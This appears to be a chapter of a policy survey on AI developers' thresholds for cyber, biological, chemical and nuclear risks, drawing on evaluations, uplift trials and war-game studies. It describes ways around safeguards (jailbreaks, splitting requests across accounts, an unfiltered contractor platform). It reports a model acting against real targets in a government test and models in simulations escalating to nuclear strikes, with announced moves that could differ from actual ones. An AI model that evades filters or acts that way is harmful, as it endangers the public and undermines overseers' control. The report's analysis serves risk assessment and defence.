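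The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which Sunak announced in 2023 under a different name, measures progress across developers. It estimates how long a task would take a human expert and then checks which tasks models can complete alone. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, models could complete tasks almost six times as long after a year, compared with less than three times as long at the slower rate.

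Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI didn't know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the February estimate counted only tasks that models completed with 80 per cent reliability, within a limit on how much text they could process. The tests were also starting to become too easy for the newest models. The measure covers a narrow set of tasks, so it can't show how much damage a model would do to a company whose staff were actively defending it. It does show that OpenAI was right to plan ahead in December.

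### What the finding changed

OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and let some of the rest continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), published on the day of the announcement. The stricter rules included isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt in development at the "critical" level, but its wording allows this partial pause because development can resume once the company has decided what the safeguards must be.

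OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. By then it had trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one in 12 still got past Astra's refusals, OpenAI also uses separate filters and investigates suspicious accounts. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests, including many that could be used for either attack or defence.

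A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack, because a user can split the work into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several accounts. OpenAI says it therefore assesses risk across whole operations and campaigns. It also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Other users got a model that sometimes interrupts legitimate work, and OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

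### Anthropic's missing threshold

In 2024, as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted, Anthropic's policy said that cyber operations "require significant investigation". Almost two years later, none of the policy's four thresholds is for cyberattacks, even though the company's June 2026 proposal to governments names offensive cyber operations as one of four catastrophic risks that the law should cover.

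The most likely explanation is that the two documents define catastrophe differently. NotPetya was far less severe than the threats to human survival that the policy covers, but it cost ten times the amount in California's definition, which the proposal recommends. Anthropic can tell governments that cyberattacks may soon do grave damage and still think that a pandemic would be much worse, without contradicting itself.

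The policy could also cover the worst cyberattacks indirectly. Once a model reaches the policy's threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That would include harm from a cyberattack. But a model could be capable of dangerous hacking well before it could automate research. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached "critical" for cybersecurity but not even "high" for AI self-improvement.

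In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's August report on its own models and called it "odd, even now" to leave cyber out of the main threat models. He said he understood the argument that cyberattack isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with it in practice.

The weak point in the case for leaving cyberattacks off Anthropic's list is that it considers only the harm they could do on their own. A thief who breaks into a developer's network and copies a model can run it without the filters that block help with biological weapons. A model that can hack its way out of a test environment is also harder to control. Cyberattacks can therefore make every other risk on the list worse, even if no cyberattack would destabilise the world by itself. Anthropic already accepts this kind of reasoning for sabotage, which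 it lists because it could raise the odds of a later catastrophe.

Anthropic's conduct also suggests that it takes the risk more seriously than its list of thresholds implies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, found that cyber had no chapter or rating in the report but drove more of its changes than anything else. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", mainly because its Mythos 5 model had acted against real targets during a British government test. Earlier, it had held Mythos 5 back from general release because the model was skilled at hacking. It later released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with broader filters, and kept Mythos 5 for invited users in Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software.

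Each company therefore ended up releasing a powerful model with extra filters and limiting access to its full cyber abilities to a selected group. Mowshowitz expects leading developers to restrict an obviously risky model even if it hasn't technically crossed a threshold, and to find a way around a threshold if crossing it seems harmless.

A threshold is still useful because it lets outsiders hold a company to what it said in advance. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be "critical", anyone could look up what that meant and what the company had promised to do. Anthropic made a careful decision about Mythos 5, but its policy would have allowed a less careful one. Anthropic should add a threshold for cyberattacks, and could base the wording on how it handled Mythos 5.

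### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

Companies need much the same skills to find flaws in their own software as criminals need to break into it. This makes it hard for AI developers to treat cyberattacks like biological weapons, since refusing every request that might help an attacker would also deny help to the people who repair software. OpenAI says it wants its models to give a significant advantage to defenders, who are often outnumbered and short of money. Its tool Aardvark, which finds flaws and proposes fixes, has discovered new vulnerabilities in open-source software.

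Defenders also have a lasting advantage, because once a software maker fixes a flaw and customers install the fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them. If models can find most of the serious flaws in a program before criminals do, the program becomes permanently harder to attack. An AI developer can give defenders early access to its models so that they have time to find and fix these flaws.

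Restricting access to a model may not give defenders much time. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan predicts that advanced cyber abilities are unlikely to stay limited to a few leading American laboratories for long. The commentary on Anthropic's report suggests that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, is already as capable as Mythos 5 and freely available, but it offers this as an opinion and cites no tests. If such abilities spread quickly, a developer achieves less by restricting its own model for long, and what defenders do in the meantime matters more.

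The slowest part of defence is often installing the fix. NotPetya used a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix more than three months earlier, but many computers still didn't have it. A hospital may be unable to restart its equipment whenever an update arrives, and a factory may depend on machines whose maker no longer exists. AI can find a flaw in hours, but that doesn't help the hospital or the factory update any faster.

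Publishing a fix can help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. One of OpenAI's tests measures this skill by giving a model a known flaw and its fix and asking for an exploit. Astra got a perfect score, though OpenAI thinks the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. It also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 flaws disclosed too recently to have been in its training data. If models shorten the time between a fix and an attack from weeks to hours, organisations that update slowly could become less safe even as the software improves.

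Over the next few years, the balance between attackers and defenders will probably differ from one target to another. Large technology companies may gain an advantage over attackers because they can find flaws with the best models and send out fixes automatically. Hospitals, water companies and small manufacturers are more likely to fall behind, and an attack on critical systems would do much of its harm through places like these. Anthropic proposes that governments pay for stronger infrastructure and faster recovery, and warns that such investments take years and can't be made during a crisis.

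## Biological and chemical weapons

Biological weapons come first on nearly every developer's list, partly because developing and distributing a vaccine against a new virus takes many months, while a software company can often repair a flaw within days. The evidence that AI would help anyone make a biological weapon is mixed. In a large laboratory trial in 2025, novices with chatbots completed the work no more often than novices with only the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards that year anyway, because they could not rule out that their models would help.

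### Why biology comes first

A contagious disease spreads by itself, whereas an attacker with a chemical weapon needs more of the chemical to kill more people. If each patient infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited estimates that COVID-19 caused between 7 and 13 million excess deaths and cost the United States about $16 trillion. The company gives chemical weapons lower priority because attackers would probably need many separate attacks to do comparable damage, and the authorities could detect the early ones.

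Biological weapons also depend heavily on expertise, which a language model can supply. Anthropic now concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed up their development much more than that of nuclear and radiological weapons, for which the main obstacle is access to materials. The history of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo offers some support for this view. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Developers fear that a model could supply the skill such a group lacked.

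Terrorists have rarely used these weapons and have killed few people with them, which a sceptic could find reassuring. Anthropic accepts that record but thinks even a modest increase in the risk deserves high priority, because an attack could do so much damage and might come without warning. It also doubts that defenders could use AI to keep up with attackers, though they may be able to in cybersecurity.

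### Novices and skilled teams

Developers plan for two kinds of attacker. One is a person or small group with limited skill and resources who wants to make an existing weapon. The other is a skilled, well-funded team trying to design a new weapon worse than anything in nature. A novice needs a model that can teach and troubleshoot, while a skilled team needs one that can contribute original ideas and good judgement.

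| | Novices making known weapons | Skilled teams making new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it | The model could stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more |
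| OpenAI | "High": the model could give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat | "Critical": the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected to equipment |

Anthropic's threshold for novices includes using the weapon, whereas OpenAI's requires only creating it. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold first.

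Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons on 26 May 2026. The old version covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new version is based on a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets this team do work, from designing a weapon to using it, that would otherwise require hiring one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

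The change lowered the damage required to the scale of COVID-19 but raised the amount of help a model must give. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report concluded that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that finding would have put the company close to the threshold, or possibly over it.

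Anthropic said the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. "Significantly help" was vague, because a good literature search could arguably qualify. Mowshowitz accepts the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. For example, a team that already has a leading specialist might become far more dangerous if a model made that person's work several times faster. He also thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to relax a threshold when a model is approaching it.

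### Planning an attack on paper

RAND, an American research organisation, published an early test of uplift in January 2024, using models from the previous year. Twelve teams of about three people spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack on paper. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts then judged how workable the plans were. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a summary of research in the field, notes that RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. With so few teams, though, the test could have detected only a large effect.

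In December 2024, a literature review by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere concluded that existing models did "not pose an immediate risk", according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. But by April 2025, OpenAI was warning that its models were approaching its "high" threshold.

Anthropic ran its own trial in 2025 to help decide how much protection its new models needed. Participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

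| Help available | Average score | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42%, give or take 11 points | 1.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63%, give or take 13 points | 2.5 times |

Anthropic had decided that a model would need stronger safeguards if it raised scores to 2.8 times the control group's, or 70 per cent. The likely range for Sonnet 4 was well below that, but the range for Opus 4 was 50 to 76 per cent, so the trial could rule out the need for stronger safeguards only for Sonnet 4.

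A plan could earn a high score and fail in practice, because every participant who worked with Opus 4 still made critical errors. Even a plan without errors would have to be carried out in a laboratory.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran between June and August 2025 to test whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a physical laboratory either with language models or with only the internet. They attempted tasks that served as proxies for the skills a more dangerous project would require. When the study appeared, it was the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

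Four of the people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 per cent). The trial therefore showed no benefit on its main measure, but it had very few successes to compare.

The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI, with the language model group doing better on four of the five. The gap was clearest on a task that 69 per cent of this group completed, compared with 55 per cent of the control group, and they also needed less time and fewer attempts. Even this difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely than without AI) to 2.62.

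A gain of 1.4 times can multiply in a project with several steps. If someone had to complete three tasks in a row and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.7 times as high. The completion rates showed no sign of this multiplying effect, though nine successes are too few to rule it out.

Mowshowitz is not very worried by a gain of this size, because he expects AI to speed up almost all intellectual work. He would worry about a gain of ten times or more, and most of all about AI enabling people to do things they couldn't do before. The trial is mildly reassuring on that last point for mid-2025 models, since most novices failed with or without their help.

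### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

The same technology looks far more capable on written tests. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 48 per cent on a virology test on which human experts averaged 22 per cent. It also beat the human baseline on all four parts of another test of skills such as interpreting figures and understanding laboratory protocols.

Developers rely heavily on tests like these. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks, which are sets of questions that a computer can grade, made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI points out that only benchmarks allow easy numerical comparisons between companies and over time, and that outsiders can look at sample questions to see what a score means.

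But experts write the questions, using technical terms that a novice may not know. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* explains that novices also may not know what to ask next or recognise when an answer is wrong. A model could therefore give a virologist excellent help but be of little use to a beginner.

Another common explanation is that novices lack *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people gain from experience and find hard to put into words. A cook can follow a recipe exactly and still ruin a sauce because the recipe doesn't convey how the sauce looks just before it burns. If novices fail mainly because they lack this skill, even good written advice won't help them much, and this should remain a barrier as models improve. Anthropic notes that experts disagree about how important tacit knowledge is.

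The strongest evidence against relying on the 2025 trial's result comes from participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study of these conversations for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Some novices may therefore have failed because they followed it. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial's result may already be out of date.

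Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) wrote *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* with several SecureBio colleagues, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They object that "tacit knowledge" can refer to any know-how an experiment requires, from basic technique to rare skill. Since some misuse would require only basic skills, they think security experts risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

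The reanalysis makes the original result less reassuring, but it doesn't show that novices could complete the work with today's models. Better advice helps only if people understand it and can carry it out. A new trial with 2026 models could test whether inaccurate advice or a lack of practical skill held novices back. If they still failed despite accurate advice, practical skill would be the more likely barrier. The trial should also give participants more training in using the models, as the original study suggests, because a determined attacker would have time to learn.

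### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It called this a "precautionary decision". Test results had improved enough that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons, but it had not established that the model would do so.

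OpenAI made a similar choice on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. This was the first system OpenAI treated as "high" for biology and chemistry, although the company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI followed the same policy a year later with Astra's cyber abilities.

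This approach makes sense because a company that protects a dangerous model too lightly may contribute to an epidemic that nobody can reverse, whereas excessive protections on a harmless model frustrate biologists who have legitimate questions. That frustration still matters, and Anthropic reduces it by exempting some users from its filters after checking them individually or through their employers. One large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions.

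The filters are separate AI systems that read what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material in real time. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for finding a new jailbreak that works across many questions. It concentrates on such jailbreaks because it expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Mowshowitz is less sure, since someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. Anthropic admits it can't be confident about this, though its filters are also meant to block brief requests.

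Later assessments made the precaution look wise. In February 2026 Anthropic said its best-protected models might meet the threshold for novices, though it was highly uncertain. Two months later it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed that threshold, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment. The model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time. Because Anthropic had acted in 2025, it had almost a year to develop and test its filters before then.

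After Anthropic decided to apply stronger safeguards to every model at least as capable as Opus 4, it reserved its expensive planning trial for weaker models that might not need them. Its February 2026 report therefore listed the 2025 result for Opus 4 instead of a new one for Opus 4.6. This is a sensible way to decide which models to protect, but it doesn't show the public how much help the most capable models would give if their safeguards failed.

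### The evidence on new weapons

Anthropic bases its case for low risk from new weapons on what its models still do badly. In a test that asked for creative designs of harmless biological agents, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. Anthropic considers this result weak evidence because it is unclear how the score relates to the ability to make a weapon.

Longer exercises exposed more problems. When experts with PhDs used the model to help write a difficult laboratory protocol, their work contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the dangerous level of ability. Specialists who questioned the model over two days found it useful for surveying research and producing ideas quickly. But it was overconfident, invented citations and had trouble telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

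Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the later Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees that the model probably does not meet the threshold for new weapons, but finds the testing limited. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which could have made the model look weaker than it is. Anthropic had given outside assessors access to a similar version of the model to assess other risks, but disclosed no such check for chemical and biological risks.

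Models already beat human baselines on many automated tests, so the case for low risk now depends largely on experts continuing to find that the models have poor strategic judgement. Few experts make these assessments, so individual opinions matter. If three people assess a model, replacing one of them could change the result.

Actual misuse has also involved people with training. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's commentary on the misuse report Anthropic published in September, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder notes that Anthropic blocked the activity voluntarily and argues that the law offers no comparable protection.

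Scientists are harder to guard against than novices because much of the work that could help them build weapons can also lead to medicines and vaccines. As of February, Anthropic had not extended its filters to every use that might contribute to new weapons. It said that doing so could seriously hold back beneficial research, and that it did not know whether any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to cover the most likely routes to misuse if a model crosses the threshold. This is a reasonable compromise if the company identifies those routes correctly.

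### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological filters had not covered the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the records that would have alerted reviewers. Outside suppliers had vetted the contractors, and many of those suppliers had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic's February report had described careful checks on the people the company exempted from the filters, but it didn't mention the tens of thousands of contractors working without the filters.

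After it found the problem, Anthropic had a model search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and 30 of the safety-testing conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful had possible harmful applications. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

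That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a model identifying dangerous conversations. The model might have missed an attacker who asked about seemingly harmless subjects, and staff read only a small fraction of the conversations it flagged. The review is good evidence that nobody openly sought help with a weapon on these platforms, but weaker evidence that nobody did so discreetly.

A separate failure involved the same platforms. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to several models. These included Mythos Preview, which they could use without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Mowshowitz reports that the company checked the records and considered the risk low.

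Both failures made Anthropic less confident in its own assessments. The company wrote that the filter gap made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". It also revised the risk rating in its February report from "very low" to "low", because that report had not considered the contractor platforms.

In 2025, Anthropic's precautions concentrated on people who might trick the filters, and the company had more than 100 outsiders a month trying to do so. That work could not reveal traffic that never reached a filter. Mowshowitz now thinks there is a good chance that anyone who claims to have beaten the safeguards went around them. To look for such gaps, an outside reviewer could ask for a list of every way people can reach a model, then send harmless test requests through each one to see whether the filters respond.

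## Nuclear and radiological weapons

In 2023 a TechCrunch reporter called CBRN threats one of the more "far-fetched" parts of OpenAI's list. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have each moved nuclear weapons down or off their lists. They mainly asked whether a model could help someone build a bomb, which is very hard even with good advice. But nine countries already have nuclear weapons, and AI could affect whether they use them.

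### Building, advising and hacking

A terrorist group or a government could use a model to help it build a weapon. Officials in a country that already has nuclear weapons could follow a model's advice in a crisis and use a weapon they would otherwise have held back. Hackers could also use a model to break into nuclear command systems, the networks that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the armed forces. A false warning might lead a president to retaliate for an attack that never happened.

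Developers' lists mainly cover help with building weapons. OpenAI's 2025 definition of the category describes a model that could enable someone to create a radiological threat, or could enable or greatly speed up the development of a nuclear one "while remaining undetected". California's SB 53 likewise concerns help with creating or releasing a weapon. OpenAI's 2026 framework for regulators also mentions the use of such weapons, but discusses only the obstacles to making a nuclear one.

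Developers address attacks on command systems and bad advice in a crisis only indirectly, under other risk categories. OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyberattack lists "hacking military or industrial systems" as one way a single attacker could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says its threshold for misaligned AI may eventually apply to systems used in government. That threshold concerns sabotage, so a model that gave a president reckless advice with no hidden aim would not cross it.

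### Why a bomb is hard to build

OpenAI explained in 2026 why it concentrates on biological and chemical weapons instead. Building a nuclear weapon requires specialised equipment, fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and a great deal of expertise, much of which governments keep secret. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It promised to keep working on threat models and to consult national security officials about how to assess the risk.

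The shortage of fissile material is a good reason to think the risk is low, because a group without any can't make a bomb however good its instructions are. Secrecy is a weaker reason, because it makes a model's answers harder to check for OpenAI as well as for an attacker. A company can't easily find out how much its model has pieced together from public sources if its staff aren't allowed to see the correct answers.

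OpenAI's reasoning therefore applies best to terrorists. A government with its own reactors and engineers may already have a way to get fissile material and lack mainly experience. A model could make a considerable difference by helping such a country solve engineering problems faster or hide its work from inspectors. OpenAI's 2025 definition allows for this, since it covers speeding up a weapons programme as well as making one possible.

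### How the category shrank

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked nuclear weapons as part of CBRN, but in April 2025 the company made nuclear and radiological weapons a Research Category, with no threshold. OpenAI said it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the American government if a model showed dangerous nuclear ability. The full CBRN heading returned in the 2026 framework for regulators. The upper two of that framework's three tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, and a model dangerous only in nuclear matters would fit none of the three.

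Anthropic's policy dropped nuclear weapons in two steps. Version 2.2, from May 2025, had two CBRN thresholds. The lower one concerned help for people with a basic technical education. Anthropic assumed that they had money and up to a year, and compared the model's help with what was online in 2023. The higher threshold still had nuclear weapons in its name and covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, but by then an appendix defined it entirely in terms of biology. The test was whether, with the model's help, a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists could come close to a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

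Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the name too. The policy's list of changes doesn't explain why, but Anthropic's risk report from the same month said the main obstacle to nuclear weapons was access to materials.

The change probably made little practical difference to the lower threshold. A model would almost certainly be able to help a science graduate make a toxin long before it could help one make a nuclear bomb, so its biological abilities would have triggered the safeguards first. It matters more for help with a government's nuclear programme. Such help could still fall under Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but the company doesn't yet test for it there.

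### Radiological devices

A radiological device, or "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material, often with ordinary explosives, but produces no nuclear explosion. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, so the material is easier to get than fissile material, but the device would do far less harm than a nuclear weapon. The blast might well kill more people than the radiation, and much of the cost would come from cleanup and unusable buildings.

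Such an attack would almost certainly fall below OpenAI's 2025 threshold. It could more easily meet California's, since contamination in the centre of a large city might cause over $1 billion in damage. But a crude device requires much less expertise than a nuclear weapon, so a model could help less. The attacker's main problem would still be getting the radioactive material.

### A filter built with the government

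Anthropic partly got around the secrecy problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure setting. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let the company's staff use it.

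Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the launch on 21 August. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

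These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2 or 3 per cent. In real use, nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a low rate matters. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a classifier screening 100,000 harmless conversations and 10 dangerous ones would flag about 1,000 of the harmless ones and nine or ten of the dangerous ones.

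The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

The project shows that a company can, with a government's help, guard against a danger it isn't allowed to study fully. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. The results don't measure how much Claude could help someone build a weapon, and the NNSA's year of testing is better evidence on that question.

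### Language models in war games

Researchers have studied how models behave in a nuclear crisis by having them play the leaders of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment. In each run, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: one peaceful at the start, one following an invasion and one following a cyberattack. They ran each model ten times in each scenario and didn't tell the models that the scenarios were simulated.

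GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in the simulations. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear strikes made up 0.13 to 0.21 per cent of actions. Because each run contained hundreds of actions, GPT-3.5's 0.21 per cent in the peaceful scenario came to an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes per simulated fortnight.

The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear strikes, or roughly 20 in each run. It once explained an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." These results suggest that safety training makes a large difference, though the researchers warned that people can undo it fairly easily.

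The models in that experiment are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in a two-sided crisis loosely based on the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents that sometimes made a nuclear move more extreme than the model had chosen.

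In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, an attack on the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
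| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both by accident) |

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing badly. After a nuclear threat or strike, opponents reduced their aggression only about a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every time to the other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of the games. In one, it held back for 18 turns and then, just before time ran out, ordered nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited" to military targets. The accident rule turned the strikes into all-out war. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so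 the deadline may not explain the whole change.

### What a simulated crisis can show

Payne's most alarming figures are partly a result of the game's rules. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. The rules for winning did not take deaths into account. The models could see how territory had shifted after earlier turns, so they could have learned that escalating gained territory. Payne had also told one side that its leader was unpredictable and tolerated high risks. A player trying to win such a game should escalate often, so the 95 per cent figure may partly reflect good play.

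Payne argues, in reply to a related criticism, that all three models had the same instructions and still behaved very differently, so the setting can't have determined everything. That is a fair point about the differences between models, which are the most useful part of the results. But it doesn't show that the overall rate of nuclear use is reliable, because rules that reward escalation would raise the rate for every model.

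Neither experiment had people play the same game for comparison. Rivera and colleagues note that human players in similar war games tend to be more cautious, and suggest that models may have learned to escalate from academic writing, which covers how wars escalate more than how they end. They haven't tested that explanation, and they describe their work as a proof of concept. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

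A simulation can show that a model's restraint depends on how the situation is described. A developer that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it was safe, perhaps even timid. A simulation can't, however, give the probability that a real country will launch a missile.

The experiments also gave the models full control, although Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A more realistic danger is that officials come to rely on a model's advice. Rivera and colleagues worry that busy people might approve its suggestions with little thought, so the model would effectively make the decisions. A better experiment would put experienced officials through the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their choices. This would measure the model's effect on decisions, as uplift trials measure its effect on laboratory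 work.

### The American and Chinese promise of human control

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and included no way to check whether either side complied.

Donald Trump and Xi have since made broader but vaguer promises. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents that involve AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). On 20 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent said that "SI" must not be "autonomous for major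 military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders prefer to the term "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

A nuclear strike is a major military action, so the new understanding should cover it. But Bessent spoke of humans being "involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which is weaker than the control that Biden and Xi had affirmed. He was speaking in a television interview, so his wording shouldn't be given too much weight. A week later, though, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

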